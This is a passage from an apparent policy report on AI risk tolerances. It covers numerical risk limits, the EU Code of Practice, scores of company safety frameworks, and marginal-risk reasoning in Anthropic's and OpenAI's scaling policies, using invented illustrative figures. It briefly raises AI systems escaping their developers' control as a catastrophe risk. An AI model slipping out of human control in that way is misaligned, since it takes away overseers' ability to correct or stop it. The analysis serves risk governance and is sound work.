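A rule is itself an option, so a regulator can also compare a mixed rule with a single limit and with case-by-case decisions. Under the mixed rule, the regulator sets an upper and a lower limit and studies only the plants in between. Suppose again that there are 100 plants and that a full study costs $3 million per plant, while a quick check against a limit costs $100,000 per plant. Suppose also that 25 plants fall between the two limits. The losses in this table are also invented. They include money wasted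 on excessive safety and the value placed on deaths that a better decision would have avoided.

| Rule | Checks and studies | Losses from wrong decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single limit | $10 million | $400 million | $410 million |
| Study every plant | $300 million | None | $300 million |
| Two limits, with studies in between | $85 million | $60 million | $145 million |

The single limit is the worst rule here because it leads to mistakes like choosing design E over F. But the table's totals hold only if every study is honest. If companies slant the studies and the resulting mistakes cost an average of $2 million per study, the total cost of studying every plant rises to $500 million, which makes that rule worse than the single limit. The mixed rule's total rises only to $195 million because it relies on 25 studies instead of 100.

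This reasoning does not apply to a limit based purely on rights, because defenders of such a limit do not claim it is the cheapest rule. But HSE does not treat its limits as absolute. It allows emergency crews to exceed the limit for short periods while saving lives, so a large enough benefit can still justify exceeding it.

If a regulator waives a fixed limit whenever a company shows that another option would be better, companies will hire analysts to argue for waivers, and the limit will no longer be predictable or cheap to enforce. If the regulator never waives it, some plants will have to close even when their replacements are more dangerous. A regulator can reduce both problems by announcing in advance which reasons will justify a waiver and requiring the company to prove that they apply.

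## Standalone risk tolerance numbers for frontier AI

Regulators have used numerical limits for reactors and aircraft for decades, and several researchers want something similar for AI. A developer would have to keep the probability of a stated harm, such as a major cyberattack, below a figure set before anyone knows which models the developer will want to release.

### From a limit on risk to a test score

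*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compared three things a limit could apply to. The computing power used in training is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. A model's abilities are a better guide, and a developer can test them. The risk itself is what matters to the public, but nobody could estimate it reliably.

Koessler and colleagues recommended that a developer first set a limit on risk, then work out which abilities would push the risk above it, and base most decisions on tests of those abilities. The limit might be that AI must not raise the chance of criminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. They did not specify either number. They also thought the limit should inform decisions but not determine them. A developer that exceeded it might, for example, have to notify its board or a regulator,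 or run more tests.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a developer state the most risk it will accept and stop development if its safeguards cannot keep the risk below that level. In the paper's fictional example, a model that scores 60 percent on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, needs a specified level of protection against theft. This requirement is meant to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1 percent per year.

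The method links the limit, the model's abilities and the strength of the safeguards, so any two of them determine the third. If a model without safeguards would have a 5 percent chance per year of enabling a $500 million attack, the safeguards must remove at least 80 percent of that risk to meet a limit of 1 percent. For a more capable model with a 20 percent chance, they must remove at least 95 percent. In general, the share they must remove is 1 − *T*/*R*, where *T* is the limit and *R* is the risk without safeguards. Campos and colleagues expected developers to have few effective safeguards, so a developer would mostly have to limit its models' abilities.

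Campos and colleagues suggested surveying experts in several rounds to arrive at the 5 percent. The experts might say which hacking tasks a model would have to complete to add ten percentage points to a criminal group's chance of getting malicious software into a large company. Campos and colleagues acknowledged that connecting test scores to real risks in this way was still hard. Their 1 percent is only an illustration, and they thought regulators should set the real figure through a democratic process.

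### Figures borrowed from reactors and aircraft

Koessler and colleagues write that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and that few did a systematic cost-benefit analysis. Proposals for AI often borrow limits too. In December 2025 the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked AI companies to prove that they could reduce the annual risk of losing control of AI to one in 100 million, which he compared with the requirements for nuclear reactors. Russell thinks humans could no longer ensure their own survival after losing control of AI, so his figure is in effect a ceiling on extinction risk. With eight billion people alive, it allows 80 expected deaths a year.

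Nuclear practice does not lead to a single limit for extinction risk. Many regulators limit an individual's annual risk of death to one in a million. Applied to extinction, that would allow 8,000 expected deaths a year. Dutch nuclear regulators also limit the annual probability of accidents that kill many people. This limit tightens with the square of the number of deaths, from 1 in 100,000 for ten deaths to 1 in 10 million for 100. Extended to eight billion deaths, the formula gives about 1 in 64 billion trillion per year. Nobody designed the Dutch rule for extinction, but a developer or critic looking for a nuclear precedent could cite either figure.

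Limits can differ greatly even for accidents of the same size. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. British authorities considered an annual probability above 1 in 10,000 unacceptable for the transport of dangerous substances, while the Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels was 1 in a billion. Differences in the cost of greater safety might explain part of that gap, but a developer that copies either figure also adopts any assumptions about cost behind it.

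The best-known aviation figure is that a failure of an aircraft's systems should prevent safe flight and landing less than once in a billion flight hours. Aviation regulators started from a record of about one serious accident per million hours and attributed about a tenth of those accidents to system failures. They then assumed that an aircraft had about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and allowed each one a hundredth of the rate for system failures. The figure therefore combines a form of bootstrapping with a rough guess about the number of possible failures.

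A developer that used this figure would also have to decide what counts as an hour. Campos and colleagues convert it to one catastrophe in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. If an hour means an hour of the company's operations, the limit for AI is also one catastrophe in about 114,000 years. But if it means an hour of one running copy of a model, and a million copies run all year, the limit allows almost nine catastrophes a year.

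### What the European code requires

The EU's Code of Practice lets each developer choose its own risk limit. Under the final text, which Samwald and colleagues drafted, signatories must write down how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable. For each of the four specified risks, they must define measurable tiers based on what their models can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must also describe the safeguards each tier requires and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far.

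The tiers do not have to include probabilities, but the developer must estimate the probability and severity of each harm separately. A verbal rating such as "moderate" is enough. The code also requires a safety margin for abilities that the tests missed, improvements after testing, and people bypassing the safeguards. For example, if better tools typically raise a model's score by ten points after release, a developer whose tier starts at 60 might treat a score of 50 as reaching that tier.

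If the risk is not acceptable, the developer may not proceed until it has added safeguards or restricted the model, and then reassessed the risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it critical that developers set their criteria in advance, so that they cannot adjust their tolerance just before a release. A developer can still change its criteria later if it records how and why. It must send the new version to the EU's AI Office, which can at least ask about the timing.

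The developer must also explain in detail to the AI Office why the risk is acceptable and list the conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. The explanation does not have to compare the release with delaying the model or releasing it to fewer people. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could start enforcing the underlying rules.

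### What company frameworks state

Nine companies' safety policies contain capability thresholds, according to METR. A threshold might be the ability to give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that such thresholds mainly capture whether a harm is possible. The likelihood of the harm also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to make a weapon and how well others can stop them.

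*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) is the most detailed check of whether companies state a risk tolerance. It was written for SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, and scores 12 companies' frameworks from 0 to 100 percent on 65 weighted criteria. Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others reviewed every score for consistency. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

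| Company | Whole framework | Stated risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 33 percent | 16 percent |
| Meta | 21 percent | 22 percent |
| xAI | 16 percent | 13 percent |
| Nine others | 8 to 34 percent | Mostly below 10 percent |

The median score for a whole framework was 18 percent. A company that combined the best practice found on each criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most companies could have improved a lot by copying their competitors.

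Several companies described the harms they wanted to prevent. xAI named more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But no company gave the maximum probability of such harm it would accept, and almost none explained how it had sought outside advice on its risk tolerance.

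The scores depend on the framework used to assign them, which Campos and colleagues had proposed. Three researchers worked on both papers, and SaferAI had also helped to write one of the 12 frameworks being scored. A company that rejected numerical limits after careful thought would score as badly as one that had never considered them. The finding that no framework contained a maximum probability is more reliable, since anyone can check it by reading the frameworks.

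Stelling and colleagues also scored only what companies had written, not how well the commitments were designed or whether the companies kept them. xAI had committed to sharing test results but released Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them.

A 2026 revision of the evaluation mentions the policy Anthropic adopted that February but still scores the May 2025 version. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, earlier versions of the policy linked capability levels to safeguards meant to keep catastrophic risk acceptable.

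The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which covers developments up to 3 June, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. The institute gave Anthropic the highest grade for safety frameworks, a B−, and failed DeepSeek and Mistral.

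### What a limit leaves out

Suppose the limit is a 1 percent chance per year of a $500 million cyberattack, and a company has three ways to release a new model. All the figures are invented, and the money amounts are per year.

| Option | Chance of attack | Expected damage | Cost of safeguard | Benefit to users | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release it as it is | 0.9 percent | $4.5 million | None | $50 million | $45.5 million |
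| Release it with a filter | 0.1 percent | $0.5 million | $0.2 million | $50 million | $49.3 million |
| Release it to vetted customers only | 0.05 percent | $0.25 million | None | $10 million | $9.75 million |

All three options meet the limit, so the company may release the model without the filter, although $200,000 would remove eight-ninths of the risk.

The limit can also rule out the better option, as with designs E and F for the chemical plant. It would forbid a model with a 1.2 percent risk and benefits worth $300 million a year, although the expected damage is only $6 million.

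Koessler and colleagues reply that regulators should consider benefits when they set a limit, even if they ignore benefits when they apply it. Shipping regulators have tried this, using company revenue to estimate how much benefit aviation provides per death it causes and applying the same ratio to ships. But many benefits of AI, such as scientific discoveries, may never appear in a company's revenue. A limit based on the average model would still be too lax for some models and too strict for others.

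The limit also does not show who bears the risk. The attack could hit a hospital that never uses the model, while the company and its customers receive the $50 million.

Ziosi and colleagues distinguish criteria for accepting a risk from criteria for choosing between options such as release, delay, restriction and further safeguards. A tolerance number provides only a criterion for acceptance. They also warn that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to decisions that involve high uncertainty and harms that are hard to quantify, and that other decision methods remain largely untested for frontier AI.

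That warning applies to the example too, but the comparison is more reliable than the limit. If every risk in the table were ten times higher or ten times lower, releasing the model with the filter would still have the highest net benefit. But a tenfold increase would raise the risk of releasing the model as it is to 9 percent, far above the limit. The company can therefore be confident that it should install the filter even if it doesn't know whether it complies with the limit.

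### Adding up the limits

A limit for each developer does not cap the total. Suppose eight developers each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe every year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe over ten years is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^80 = 0.008

or about 0.8 percent. The total grows further if the limit applies separately to each danger or each model.

| What each limit of 1 in 10,000 per year covers | Chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years |
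|---|---|
| All eight developers together | 0.1 percent |
| Each of eight developers | 0.8 percent |
| Each of four dangers at each developer | 3.1 percent |
| Each of four dangers for each of five models a developer runs | 14.8 percent |

These totals assume that every developer is exactly at the limit. The total is lower if some developers are well below it, or if a shared flaw would cause several to fail at once. If all eight developers could fail only together, because of a single shared flaw, the ten-year risk would be about 0.1 percent.

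A regulator could start from the total instead. To keep the ten-year risk from eight independent developers at 0.1 percent, it would have to limit each one to a risk of about 1 in 80,000 per year. If eight more companies entered the market, it would have to halve that limit or accept twice the total risk. If it halved the limit, existing developers might object that the newcomers had used up part of their allowance.

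Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI, and describe how a developer could divide a risk budget between abilities. But someone also has to divide the total between developers, and giving each an equal share might waste the budget on the least useful models. The EU code requires developers to judge each danger from a model and the model's overall risk, but not the total risk across the industry.

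Rocket launch rules are a precedent for combining limits. US regulators used to limit each of three dangers (explosive debris, toxic gas and blast) to 30 in a million. In 2016 they replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined. The permitted total hardly changed, but operators could now accept more of one danger if they reduced another.

### What anyone can show about very small risks

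A clean record is weak evidence that a catastrophe is very unlikely. If none has happened in *n* independent years of operation, the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval for the yearly risk is about 3/*n*. Eight developers operating for ten years provide 80 developer-years, so a clean record would show only that the risk was below about 3.7 percent per developer per year. Showing that the risk was below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 developer-years without a catastrophe, and showing that it met Russell's limit would take about 300 million.

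Tests can provide much more data, but on a narrower question. If 10,000 attempts to get round a model's safeguards all fail, a developer can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such attempts succeed. If people make a million such attempts a year, up to about 300 could still succeed. The harm that follows depends on those people's skill and intentions and on other people's defences, which the test does not measure. Stelling and colleagues found that no company had set a clear numerical standard even for this narrower question.

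Analysts can estimate the risk of a catastrophe by breaking it into steps, much as aviation engineers combine the failure rates of separate parts. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different experts about each stage of a biological attack, from the initial idea to the release. Because nobody estimates the overall probability directly, it is harder to deliberately reach a convenient figure.

But multiplying estimates compounds their uncertainty. Suppose an attack has five stages, each with an estimated 10 percent chance of success if the earlier ones succeed. The whole attack then has an estimated 1 in 100,000 chance of success. If each stage's estimate could be three times too high or too low, the true chance could be anywhere from about 1 in 400 to 1 in 24 million. Independent errors would partly cancel out, but experts who share a mistaken view of AI would tend to err in the same direction.

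The forecasters who debated AI risk for eight weeks disagreed about its size by more than a factor of 100. The worried group's median estimate was a 20 percent chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. If the risk is constant, these are about 1 in 340 and 1 in 63,000 per year. A limit of 1 in 10,000 per year for all AI combined would fall between them, so a regulator's finding on whether the industry complied would depend on which group it believed.

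Averaging the estimates does not help much, because the higher one dominates. The average would meet the limit only if the regulator gave the worried group less than a 3 percent chance of being right. Few regulators could justify being that sure the group is wrong about a technology without a long record.

Russell's limit avoids this dispute because AI would fail it on either group's estimate. Even the sceptics' figure is about 1,600 times the limit. In practice, the limit requires companies to hold off until someone can prove that their systems are safe. That may be the right policy, but the case for it depends on what the delay would achieve and what people would lose by it, not on a comparison with reactors.

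### Whether an unstated tolerance is any better

Supporters of numerical limits have a good reply to much of this. Campos and colleagues argue that a developer that states no risk tolerance still sets one through its choice of safeguards, and that most outsiders cannot tell what it is.

If a company states its risk limit, critics can ask why it accepts a 1 percent chance of a $500 million attack, and whether it would accept the same risk to its own property. They can also compare the risks it allows from different dangers. If the company allows a 1 in 1,000 risk of killing 1,000 people in a cyberattack but only a 1 in 100,000 risk of killing as many with a pathogen, it should explain the difference or move some of its safety budget to cybersecurity. Koessler and colleagues concede that published risk estimates would allow this comparison even without a limit.

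A written limit also makes it easier to notice when a company lowers its standards. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds and that its final version did not. Outsiders could see the change only because xAI had published the earlier numbers. Grok 4's results on hacking tests exceeded the draft's thresholds.

Companies have a legal reason to keep their risk tolerances vague. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, and a promise to keep risk below 1 percent is easier to break, and easier to prove broken, than a promise to keep it "acceptable". Legislators who want numbers may therefore have to require them from every company.

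The reply makes a strong case for publishing estimates and the reasons for a decision, but a weaker one for applying one number to every decision. A company that releases a model at a risk of 0.9 percent because no filter exists might reject the same risk once someone invents one.

### What a number needs beside it

The first requirement is a precise definition of the harm. In the cyberattack example, the limit might cover attacks anywhere in the world that cause at least $500 million in damage within 12 months and would not have happened without the model. Koessler and colleagues note that a 12-month period would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop, so different dangers may need different periods. The definition also has to specify whether the limit covers a model, a developer or the whole industry, and whether it applies to absolute or marginal risk.

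The company should then publish its estimate as a range, with the names of the people who made it and the evidence they used. It should also say in advance whether the middle or the highest estimate has to meet the limit.

The estimate belongs in a table of options like the one for the filter, which lists each option's benefits, its costs and the people who bear the risk. Outsiders should be able to add options. Ziosi and colleagues mention a method from climate planning, called robust decision making, for cases where the probabilities are too uncertain for a single calculation. It tests each option against many plausible futures. An option that does well in most of them may be a better choice than one that is best only if the central estimate is right.

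Finally, the company has to say in advance what happens if it exceeds the limit. It could pause the release while outside evaluators check the estimate and a regulator decides between the remaining options. With estimates this uncertain, an automatic ban could stop a model because of one pessimistic expert, while a note in a report would change nothing. The limit also needs a review date, because a cheaper safeguard or another developer can make it obsolete within months.

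## Judging an AI developer's risk against what competitors would do

An AI company deciding whether to release a dangerous model can argue that a rival will release a similar one within months, so holding back would hardly make the world safer. If the forecast is right, the release changes the total risk by less than the risk the model poses by itself.

Absolute risk is all the risk a system poses after safeguards, regardless of what others do. Marginal risk is the difference the system makes to total risk, compared with a chosen baseline state of the world. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most mature safety-critical industries compare absolute risk with fixed criteria, while many AI organisations increasingly rely on marginal risk.

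The options argument gives some support to this practice. A company choosing between releasing a model and holding it back should compare the two resulting worlds, and if rivals' models exist in both, the risk from those models doesn't affect the comparison. But nobody can observe the world in which the company held back.

### Choosing the baseline

Suppose the chance of a successful biological attack would be 0.1 percent a year without AI. Models already on the market raise it to 0.4 percent, and the models rivals will probably release in six months would raise it to 0.9 percent. If the company releases its own, slightly more capable model, the chance will be 1 percent, whether or not rivals release theirs.

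| Baseline | Chance of attack per year in the baseline | Marginal risk of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.1 percent | 0.9 points |
| Models already released | 0.4 percent | 0.6 points |
| Rivals' expected models as well | 0.9 percent | 0.1 points |

The company could truthfully publish any of these three figures, but the lowest is misleading for a release today because the rivals' models are still six months away. The new model adds risk at a rate of 0.6 points a year for those six months, and 0.1 points a year after that. Over the first year it adds 0.35 points, and waiting six months would avoid 0.3 of them.

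Companies use other baselines too. Ziosi and colleagues list human performance, earlier states of the world, a company's own previous model, and competitors' models. The European code also compares a model with an earlier one when it exempts models that are "similarly safe or safer." Other researchers ask how much an openly downloadable model adds to what closed models, textbooks and search engines already offer.

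Ziosi and colleagues warn that if the baseline keeps moving, total risk can gradually rise without anyone noticing. They add that outsiders cannot compare companies' figures without a shared baseline, and that measuring a model against competitors' models can make the problem worse and give everyone a false sense of safety.

The right baseline depends on who is deciding, as with the old solvent that one manufacturer could not afford to give up alone. A single company has to take its rivals' models as given, at least to the extent that its own conduct does not affect them. A government that can regulate every company could prevent the rise in risk from 0.4 to 1 percent, so the relevant figure for it is 0.6 percentage points, even if every company correctly reports a smaller one.

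### Ten developers with separate risks

Suppose ten developers each run an independent 0.5 percent risk of causing a catastrophe, perhaps by losing control of their own systems. Their combined risk is 4.9 percent. If one developer stops, the total falls to 4.4 percent. That developer's marginal risk is about 0.48 percentage points, almost as much as its absolute risk, because stopping does not make its rivals' accidents more likely.

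If a developer in this position stopped, nine-tenths of the danger would remain, but that is irrelevant to its choice. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 10,000, as in the earlier launch example, the developer's release causes an expected loss of 48. It should hold back if the release brings a benefit of only 40, whatever the other nine do.

### Two developers with one shared risk

Suppose two developers, A and B, have each built a model that could help someone make a weapon. If either model is available, there is a 3 percent chance that an attacker will succeed, and a second model would not raise that chance. A's marginal risk is therefore zero if B releases its model, and B's is zero if A releases. The two marginal risks add up to zero, but the total risk is 3 percent, and it is removed only if neither developer releases its model.

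This can happen even if neither company is selfish. Suppose each release benefits society by 100 units and a catastrophe harms it by 10,000, so a 3 percent risk of catastrophe is an expected harm of 300. The table gives the net result for society.

| | B releases | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A releases | −100 | −200 |
| A holds back | −200 | 0 |

If A expects B to release, releasing too is best for society, since the damage is the same and the second release adds a benefit of 100. If A expects B to hold back, A should hold back too. Both companies can therefore reason correctly from their forecasts and still leave society at −100 instead of zero. With these figures, A should release if it thinks the chance of B releasing is more than two in three.

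Joint restraint is more fragile when there are more developers. Suppose there are ten, and a release by any one of them creates the whole 3 percent risk. If each of the other nine is 90 percent likely to hold back, the chance that they all will is 39 percent, and A should still hold back. If each is 85 percent likely to hold back, that chance falls to 23 percent, and A should release. A small loss of trust changes the best choice, so a way to verify that rivals are holding back could be very valuable.

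Real risks fall between these two examples. The case for judging a developer by its marginal risk is strongest for misuse, where an attacker can turn to another model, and weaker for accidents involving a company's own systems.

### When a developer says it lowers the total

A developer's marginal risk could also be negative. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company was founded on the idea that its existence could lower the overall risk from AI. It would publish safety techniques for others to adopt and show by example that responsible practices are possible. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top".

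In the example of the ten developers with separate risks, one of them lowers the total only if its presence reduces the risk from each of the other nine by more than a ninth, from 0.5 percent to below about 0.44 percent. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. This is some evidence that rivals respond, but it does not show how much their risk falls. Amodei also acknowledges that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. If rivals take more risks to keep up, the necessary reduction is larger than a ninth.

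### Anthropic's policy before 2026

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and described it as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The commitment implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not build those safeguards in time.

According to GovAI, Anthropic's policy allowed the company from the start, in 2023, to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The policy's example was a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent, in a situation where AI itself would help defend against it.

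The second version, in October 2024, had a much broader exception, which no longer required a rival to be malicious or on the verge of causing a catastrophe. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then also invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

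### What changed in version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made competitors' conduct central to its reasoning. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

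In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons. First, its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Second, the US government had come to favour competitiveness over safety rules. Third, some safeguards were beyond any one company. A RAND report describes the highest level of security against model theft as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

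The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Whatever its rivals do, Anthropic will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, which include filters on what users can ask and models can answer. It recommends stronger measures, such as protecting models from theft by most state-backed hackers, for the whole industry. GovAI points out that Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards that it could weaken if rivals did not match them, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

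Anthropic also has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must estimate the absolute risk that remains from each danger after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify the risks overall. Anthropic promises to say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk other companies' models already pose.

If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and goes ahead partly because its marginal risk is lower, the report must cover four more subjects:

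- how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors
- how that comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits come from keeping its models available or advancing the frontier
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report. When marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, must also approve it. The policy does not define "major role".

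### Commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic also made three promises that depend on what its rivals do.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clearly no rival will have one soon | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every rival that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed those rivals' overall risk reduction, with a delay if necessary |
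| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

However, the policy does not commit Anthropic to any delay if it has no clear lead and even one relevant rival is careless. Suppose there are five relevant rivals, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of being able to show that it has contained the risk. The chance that at least one cannot is about 67 percent.

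The first two promises also cover only "highly capable" models. In version 3.0, that meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, a model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost. A doubling in the speed of AI progress also meets the threshold if automation is plausibly a substantial cause. AI tools that only keep progress from slowing down do not count.

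Anthropic revised the policy several times between February and July. In April it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even outside the three situations, and gave the Trust power to request an outside review. Version 3.4 requires the company to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees. Earlier versions promised them to all staff with regular clearance.

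### OpenAI's adjustment clause

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar exception, with tighter conditions. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own requirements. But it must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

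Anthropic's 2024 exception could apply when a rival was only about to pass a threshold, whereas OpenAI has to wait for an event it can confirm, which makes it harder for OpenAI to act on a mistaken forecast. OpenAI's condition about overall risk still tests marginal risk, the amount its own decision would add. In the example of two developers with a shared risk, a company could therefore follow its rival's release without adding to the total. The condition about being more protective sets a minimum level of protection, but that minimum depends on the rival's standards.

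Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that a new version of the framework was coming. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company was still using the existing version on 1 September. It classified Astra as its first model to reach the framework's "Critical" level for hacking, which means Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

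### Honest exceptions or broken promises

Karnofsky (2026), in *responsible scaling policy v3*, defended the new policy, whose development he had led. He expected some people to be upset that Anthropic was moving away from the impression that it had irrevocably committed itself. He replied that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

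The defence is accurate about the text, but it does not address the complaint that people relied on the impression that the pause commitment was binding. GovAI notes that many readers had this impression and that Anthropic failed to correct it. Those readers may now reasonably discount Anthropic's newer promises.

Still, GovAI became more favourable to the new policy after studying it. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, but it thought it would then lose its influence. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, but then it would have had a motive to argue that the added risk was small. Instead, it admitted that it might not pause and published its reasons. Under the old policy, Anthropic also had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. The company loses less by admitting to high risk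 in a Risk Report, so it may be more candid there. But because the company loses less, GovAI doubts that such a report would alarm the public or politicians as much as a pause would.

### Forecasts that fulfil themselves

A company that expects its rivals to go ahead has a reason to go ahead itself, and its rivals can then cite its decision to justify their own. In the example of two developers with a shared risk, each would correctly predict the other's release, though both would have held back if they had expected restraint. An accurate forecast therefore doesn't prove that the outcome was unavoidable.

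GovAI worries that other companies may use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding the same transparency. Anthropic can reply that its promise to match better safeguards gives rivals a reason to improve. The promise helps most when a safeguard requires little sacrifice, because its "similar or lower cost" condition excludes much of what a rival might do when safety requires giving up months of a commercial lead.

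Rivals' technical progress can also depend on the leader's. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have less capable models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal. Suppose a rival is eight months behind and the leader pauses for six. If the rival's speed is independent of the leader's, the gap shrinks to two months. If half of the rival's progress comes from copying the leader, it gains only three months and is still five behind. A company that ignores this effect will overestimate how quickly rivals would replace its model and so underestimate its own marginal risk.

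### Baselines that rise with each release

Comparing each new model with the best one on the market allows risk to drift upward gradually, as does comparing each medical device with the one before it. A fixed baseline, such as the state of the world in January 2026, would reveal the drift, but it becomes less useful for individual decisions over time. If someone has already published a dangerous model for anyone to download, no later developer can withdraw it, so attributing the whole increase in risk since the baseline to the next model would overstate how much withholding that model could reduce risk. Companies can report risk against both baselines, using the fixed one to track the total increase and the current one to compare options. Anthropic's duty to report absolute risk partly does this.

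### Companies judging their own rivals

The company that forecasts whether a competitor will release also profits from its own release. With the figures for the two developers, A should hold back if it thinks B is 60 percent likely to release, and go ahead if it thinks B is 70 percent likely to. Few outsiders could tell which estimate was more honest, because companies keep their plans secret. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether the situations its promises cover have arisen.

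Approval by the board and the Trust adds a check, but both would normally rely on the company's own analysis. Version 3.4 requires an outside review only if a model is highly capable and the public report leaves out important information, or if the Trust asks for one. GovAI concludes that Anthropic will mostly be evaluating itself for now. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports giving the government power to block training and releases. He thinks this would have many problems but would still be better than trusting companies to weigh their own risks and benefits.

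Forecasts of what competitors will do are easier to check than estimates of catastrophe. A company that predicts a rival will release a comparable model within six months will know by then whether it was right. It could file its predictions with an outside reviewer and publish the results later. If the predictions consistently overstated how fast or careless rivals were, that would be good evidence of bias.

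Judgments about benefits are harder to check. Part of Anthropic's case for staying at the frontier is that it can build AI safely and influence others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If that claim is too optimistic, the benefits analysis in a Risk Report will also be too optimistic.

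### Coordination and regulation as options

Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as accounting for the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The word "unavoidably" matters because coordination or regulation might make a rival's risk avoidable, and a comparison of only releasing and pausing leaves out both.

The companies have begun to discuss these options. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) quotes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that developers agree on common limits and not cross them until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One measure would be perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text and is usually lower for better models. Larsen and colleagues think that such a limit would help but that other proposals are better, partly because a company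 could deliberately build a very capable model with high perplexity.

Amodei wants legislation that would let the government block releases and internal training runs that pose an unacceptable risk. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development.

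GovAI argues that if the core problem is that companies cannot safely act alone, Anthropic should push harder for rules that bind them all. Karnofsky replies that sufficient regulation does not look likely. That is a reason to prepare for going without it, but a company's own lobbying affects how likely regulation is. GovAI also thinks Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals.

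### The slowdowns of 2026

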